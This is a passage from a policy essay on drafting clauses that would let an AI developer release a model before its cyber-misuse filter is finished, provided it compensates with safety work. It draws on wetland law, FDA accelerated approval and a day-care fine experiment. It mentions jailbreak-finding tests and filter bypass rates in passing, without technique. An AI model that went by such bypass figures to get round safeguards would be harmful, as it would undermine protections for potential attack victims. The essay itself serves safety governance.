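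Independent testers could check the strongest of Anthropic's results fairly easily by writing eight new questions, running the automated system against the current filters, and offering human bug hunters the same questions. If the system outperformed the bug hunters again, Anthropic could fairly claim to have a better tool for finding jailbreaks. To show that the tool had also made the public safer, the testers would need to retest the jailbreaks after Anthropic had repaired the filters and count how many still worked.

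## How to write a clause that allows a substitute

A developer that wants the option of compensating instead of limiting deployment should write the terms before it has a model ready for release. Once the model is finished, every month of argument costs revenue, so the developer has a reason to read any vague wording as permission to release. A usable clause has ten parts.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
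|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Delay would damage the company's mission | Outside testers find that a named safeguard misses its target |
| Floor | None | A minimum level of protection on release day |
| Order of preference | The developer may go straight to compensation | The developer must first avoid and reduce the risk |
| Link to the threat | Any safety research counts | Only work against the same danger, for the same people, counts |
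| Exchange rate | A sum of money | A reduction in risk larger than the risk the release adds |
| Timing | Work starts after release | Enough work is complete by release day to cover the added risk |
| Approving body | The chief executive | People who gain nothing from the release |
| Publication | A summary afterwards | The evidence and the decision, before release |
| Expiry | None | A date on which the original obligation returns |
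| Non-delivery | An explanation in the next report | Automatic withdrawal of the model |

The clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2025 take effect when a rival behaves recklessly. A company under commercial pressure may readily believe that a rival is reckless, and outsiders may struggle to check whether it is right. A trigger based on tests of the developer's own safeguard is easier to verify.

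The minimum protection limits the harm if the developer overestimates the value of its compensating action. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, people still have that protection.

The approving body also needs something definite to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. For a substitute, the case would have to show that the release and the compensating action together are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work and that critics think they can give false assurance. The approving body should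 therefore be able to order its own tests.

### Compensation as a last resort

American wetland rules require builders to avoid damage first, then minimise it, and compensate last. Environmental lawyers call this order the mitigation hierarchy. Under these rules, a builder that could build around a marsh may not drain it and dig a pond elsewhere just because that is cheaper.

Suppose a model can help people carry out cyber attacks, and its unfinished filter fails once in 50 attempts. Outside evaluators estimate that releasing the full model would add 400 serious attacks over three months. If the company switches off all help with computer security, users get past the block only once in 2,000 attempts. If attacks fall in proportion, the company has to compensate for only 10. If the clause didn't require the company to reduce harm before compensating for it, the company could leave that help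 on and try to compensate for all 400 attacks, so an error in its estimates would do far more damage.

A second rule from environmental law is that compensation must be related to the harm. For decades, a company that had broken American pollution law could get a smaller penalty by carrying out a supplemental environmental project as part of a settlement. EPA, the federal environmental regulator, requires such a project to have a strong "nexus", or connection, to the violation. A factory that polluted a river might restore the river's banks, for example, but it would struggle to justify paying for a concert hall. The project must also go beyond what the law already requires.

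Settlements can also include mitigation, which the law firm Crowell & Moring distinguishes from these projects in *Is There a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects*. Mitigation must be more closely linked to the harm, because it aims to restore conditions to what they were before the violation, and it doesn't reduce the penalty. An AI clause should require this closer link. A substitution clause lets a developer create a new risk, while a settlement deals with a violation that has already happened, so there is more reason to insist that the compensation reach the people at risk.

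Federal agencies have stopped agreeing to supplemental projects. The Department of Justice has prohibited them in settlements since February 2025, according to an April resolution by ECOS (2026), an association of state environmental agencies. EPA's December 2025 policy excludes them until the agency issues further guidance. ECOS still encourages states to use them. Beveridge & Diamond's *Environmental Enforcement Update* describes federal policy as having "whipsawed" between Republican and Democratic administrations.

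The Attorney General objected in 2025 to payments to organisations that were neither victims nor parties to the lawsuit, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The April company's grant to university researchers would be such a payment. A strong connection between the grant and the threat would answer part of the objection, since the money would at least protect the people the release endangers.

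### Release now, research later

Drug regulation has the closest model for releasing a product before finishing the research. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The maker can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if that sign is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or better. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do.

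#### How often the research arrives

The trials are often late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between 5 and 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

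Many of the 104 were not yet due, so that count understates how often makers miss deadlines. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports on a study of 100 trials that makers had finished or were due to finish by September 2021. Fifty-four were late, and only half of those had finished by then.

Some drugs given accelerated approval turn out not to work. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* tracked the 167 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 still had no final decision. The median withdrawal came 3.8 years after approval, so patients could spend years taking a drug that did not help them.

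A regulator can also lower the standard for final approval. Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* reports on 46 accelerated cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty-six had not shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but 29 had gained full approval, so at least nine gained it without showing that benefit. The researchers found that the FDA was increasingly basing full approval on the same kind of indirect evidence that had justified accelerated approval.

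#### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. Under its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), FDA generally intends to require a completion date consistent with diligent work, enough progress to expect the maker to meet that date, and at least some patients already in the trial. If later recruitment looks especially hard, FDA may require the maker to enrol every patient before approval. It may make exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases.

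Recruiting patients for a drug trial gets harder after the drug is approved, because patients who can get it from a doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. AI developers may likewise find it harder to finish a filter once the model is on sale.

The reform also lets FDA set enrolment targets and other milestones, and requires makers to report progress about every 180 days. If a maker doesn't pursue the trial diligently, FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure. It can also withdraw approval for only one use of a drug. On 30 September 2026, FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of the cancer drug Zepzelca for one group of lung cancer patients, after a trial failed to show that the drug helped them live longer. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the drug's other approved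 use was unaffected. An AI clause could similarly require a developer to withdraw one function and leave the rest of the model available.

#### What an AI developer's promise lacks

The April company's offer has almost none of these features. No regulator would have to approve the release or agree to the research plan. The research would start after the release and would mostly concern later filters, whereas a confirmatory trial tests the drug that patients are already taking. The model would stay on sale even if the research failed.

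A private agreement could supply some of the missing oversight and enforcement. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause work on dangerous models and resume only once set safety thresholds are met. They acknowledge that by default such a scheme would rely on goodwill. But developers could give an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff, and legally binding commitments could make developers liable for breaking them.

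Even with these additions, the comparison makes the AI case look better than it is. A confirmatory trial determines whether the drug should stay on the market, so it is closer to an outside evaluation that can stop a release than to a research grant. It doesn't compensate patients for the uncertainty they accept. Patients with a serious disease can also refuse the drug and stand to gain if it works, while the people harmed by a cyber attack may never have used the model.

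### When a payment weakens a duty

A clause that sets a price for early release could make developers more willing to release early. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in which more parents collected their children late after some of them introduced a fine for lateness.

The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four unchanged. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

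| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could take the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents who had felt they were imposing on a generous teacher could now feel they were buying a service, so they came late more often.

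They don't claim every fine works this way, and they expect a large enough one to reduce lateness. The effect has not appeared in every later test either. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in 2013. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin compared one year with the next, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but the design of the penalty plausibly mattered.

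#### From parents to companies

The explanation about information applies quite well to companies. Without a substitute clause, a developer that breaks its promise can't be sure whether it will face lawsuits, resignations or a new law. If its framework lets it make up for the breach by paying $50 million, the worst outcome looks much less severe. A company that expects to earn $300 million from releasing early would then be like a parent who values an extra half hour at more than 10 shekels.

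The explanation about norms applies less directly to companies. A board doesn't have to face a tired teacher, and companies already calculate what it would cost to break a rule. But boards rely on employees, some of whom care about a promise because it is a promise. If the company could keep its promise by paying, an engineer who wanted three more months to work on the filter could no longer argue that the promise required the delay.

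The experiment involved small sums, individual parents and a minor inconvenience, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be at an AI company. Still, it is a reason to make withdrawal the consequence of failure, as exclusion was in Asnières, and to avoid wording that treats payment as the end of the obligation. Parents in Haifa also kept arriving late after the fine was removed, which suggests that deleting a bad clause may not restore the attitude it replaced.

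### A model clause

The original April model should not qualify for any substitute, because outside defences against biological weapons would take too long to build. The sample clause below is therefore for the version of the case where the company's unfinished safeguards are against cyber attacks. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Trigger.** The company may use this clause only if outside testers find that its cyber filter lets through more than one in 10,000 forbidden requests, and they expect the company to fix it within three months.
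2. **Floor.** The company keeps all security functions switched off for everyone except vetted defenders. Outside testers must get past this block no more than once in 1,000 attempts. The clause never applies to models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to models whose weights the company publishes.
3. **Order of preference.** The company has already taken every other reasonable step to avoid or reduce the risk, including monitoring accounts for misuse.
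4. **Link to the threat.** Only software repairs that protect the people the release endangers count. Repairs count once users have installed them, and only if they would not have happened anyway.
5. **Exchange rate.** The repairs must prevent at least twice as many serious attacks as the release is likely to cause in the same three months.
6. **Timing.** By release day, installed repairs must be enough to prevent as many attacks as the release is likely to cause. The company must complete the rest within 30 days.
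7. **Approving body.** Four members of a panel of five outside experts must approve the release. None of them may have a financial interest in the company.
8. **Publication.** Two weeks before release, the company publishes the panel's decision, its estimates and any dissent, but no details of unrepaired flaws. It then reports progress every two weeks.
9. **Expiry.** Permission ends 90 days after release. The company may not renew it.
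10. **Non-delivery.** If the company misses the 30-day deadline, it stops admitting new customers the next day. If it is still behind 30 days later, it withdraws the model. If the panel reasonably suspects that the model contributed to a serious attack, the company suspends it within 24 hours.

The company would sign this clause as a contract with an independent body and deposit $300 million, the amount it expects to earn from releasing early. It would lose the deposit if it refused to suspend or withdraw the model. Even then, it would have no right to keep selling the model, and the independent body could still ask a court to enforce the contract.

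Suppose the block fails once in 2,000 attempts, which meets the floor, and the panel expects the release to cause 10 serious attacks in three months. The repairs must then prevent 20 serious attacks, and repairs that users have installed by release day must account for at least 10 of those. The panel approves the release for 15 April.

#### The company delivers

By 10 May, users have installed enough repairs to prevent 20 attacks. The engineers finish the filter on 1 July, and it lets through one request in 12,000. The company has met its original obligation, so it can switch the permitted security functions back on.

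Because the company didn't wait, ten million customers got the rest of the model 77 days sooner. By the panel's estimates, there are also 10 fewer attacks than if the company had waited and repaired nothing. If the panel overestimated the effect of the repairs by a factor of two, the repairs only cancel out the attacks that the release caused. If it overestimated by more than that, the release made people less safe, and the floor would then be their main protection.

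#### The company delivers late

By 15 May, the installed repairs are enough to prevent only 14 attacks, because several small water utilities have nobody to do the work. The company stops admitting new customers on 16 May. By 14 June, the repairs are enough to prevent only 17 attacks, so the company withdraws the model.

The product should be withdrawn because the missing repairs were the margin for error. This holds even though 10 million customers lose a product they use, and the panel estimates that the repairs already prevent more attacks than the release causes. Delay can also be a warning. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals and found that drugs with low benefit or safety concerns took longer to gain full approval. Similarly, a repair programme may be late because the work is harder than its planners thought, in which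 case their other estimates may be wrong too.

The company should warn customers in April that their access could end in June. If it doesn't, their dependence on the model will become an argument for extending the deadline. The clause stops new sign-ups first so that the company has a strong reason to catch up before existing customers lose access.

#### An attack comes first

On 5 May someone gets past the block and uses the model to disable a water utility's pumps. The company suspends the model within a day. It can't defend the release by pointing to attacks that the repairs prevented elsewhere, because the clause requires suspension no matter how many they prevented. The town's residents keep all their legal claims against the company.

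It may take weeks to establish whether the attacker used this model or a rival's, so the clause requires only reasonable suspicion. If the company finds from its logs after two weeks that the attacker used another model, it can resume the release, having lost two weeks of sales. If the attacker did use its model, the panel must approve a new safety case before the company can release the model again.

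A clause should require a response to harm even if the promised research is unfinished, as the case of the drug Tavneos shows. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although agency experts had argued against approval. FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, but only 21 had enrolled by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to investigate.

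### Abuse and disuse

Critics could object that any such clause invites abuse. Much depends on estimates of attacks that never happen, and a company could look for panel members whose estimates tend to be generous. A panel of five people would probably be easier to pressure than a regulator with legal powers and a large staff, and even such a regulator sometimes approves products against expert advice. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found problems with three, which FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees. Two of the three are now off the market.

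But developers can make exceptions even without such a clause. Companies already have looser exceptions, and they can rewrite a promise before it becomes burdensome. A company that used the model clause would have to publish test results, estimates and a vote, which would give critics much more to examine. The floor and the expiry date would also protect people if the estimates were wrong.

This reply works only if the clause replaces the looser exceptions. A company that kept both would use whichever was easier. It should therefore also promise not to apply policy changes to any model it has already begun to train. If a developer won't accept that condition, or nobody independent can enforce the contract, a plain promise to wait is safer than a clause that allows a substitute.

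The opposite objection is that nobody would use so strict a clause. To release its model 77 days early, the company would have to organise a large repair programme, tie up $300 million and risk a public withdrawal. Many companies would prefer to wait for the filter. That would still be good for the public, because the original obligation would stay in force and the company could still pay for repairs as a complement.

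Strict conditions don't always stop people from using an exception. Congress tightened the rules for accelerated drug approval in 2022, but FDA still granted 14 new accelerated approvals between January and early December 2025, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. Drug makers can't sell a drug without FDA's permission, whereas many AI developers can change their own policies. Developers are therefore likely to use a strict clause only if they can't escape the obligation behind it.

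A developer may also refuse to adopt the clause because its rivals have nothing similar. AI Lab Watch suggests a conditional commitment for such cases. The company promises to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same, and it explains what would count as assurance. For this clause, each company could publish a signed contract that takes effect once the others have signed theirs.
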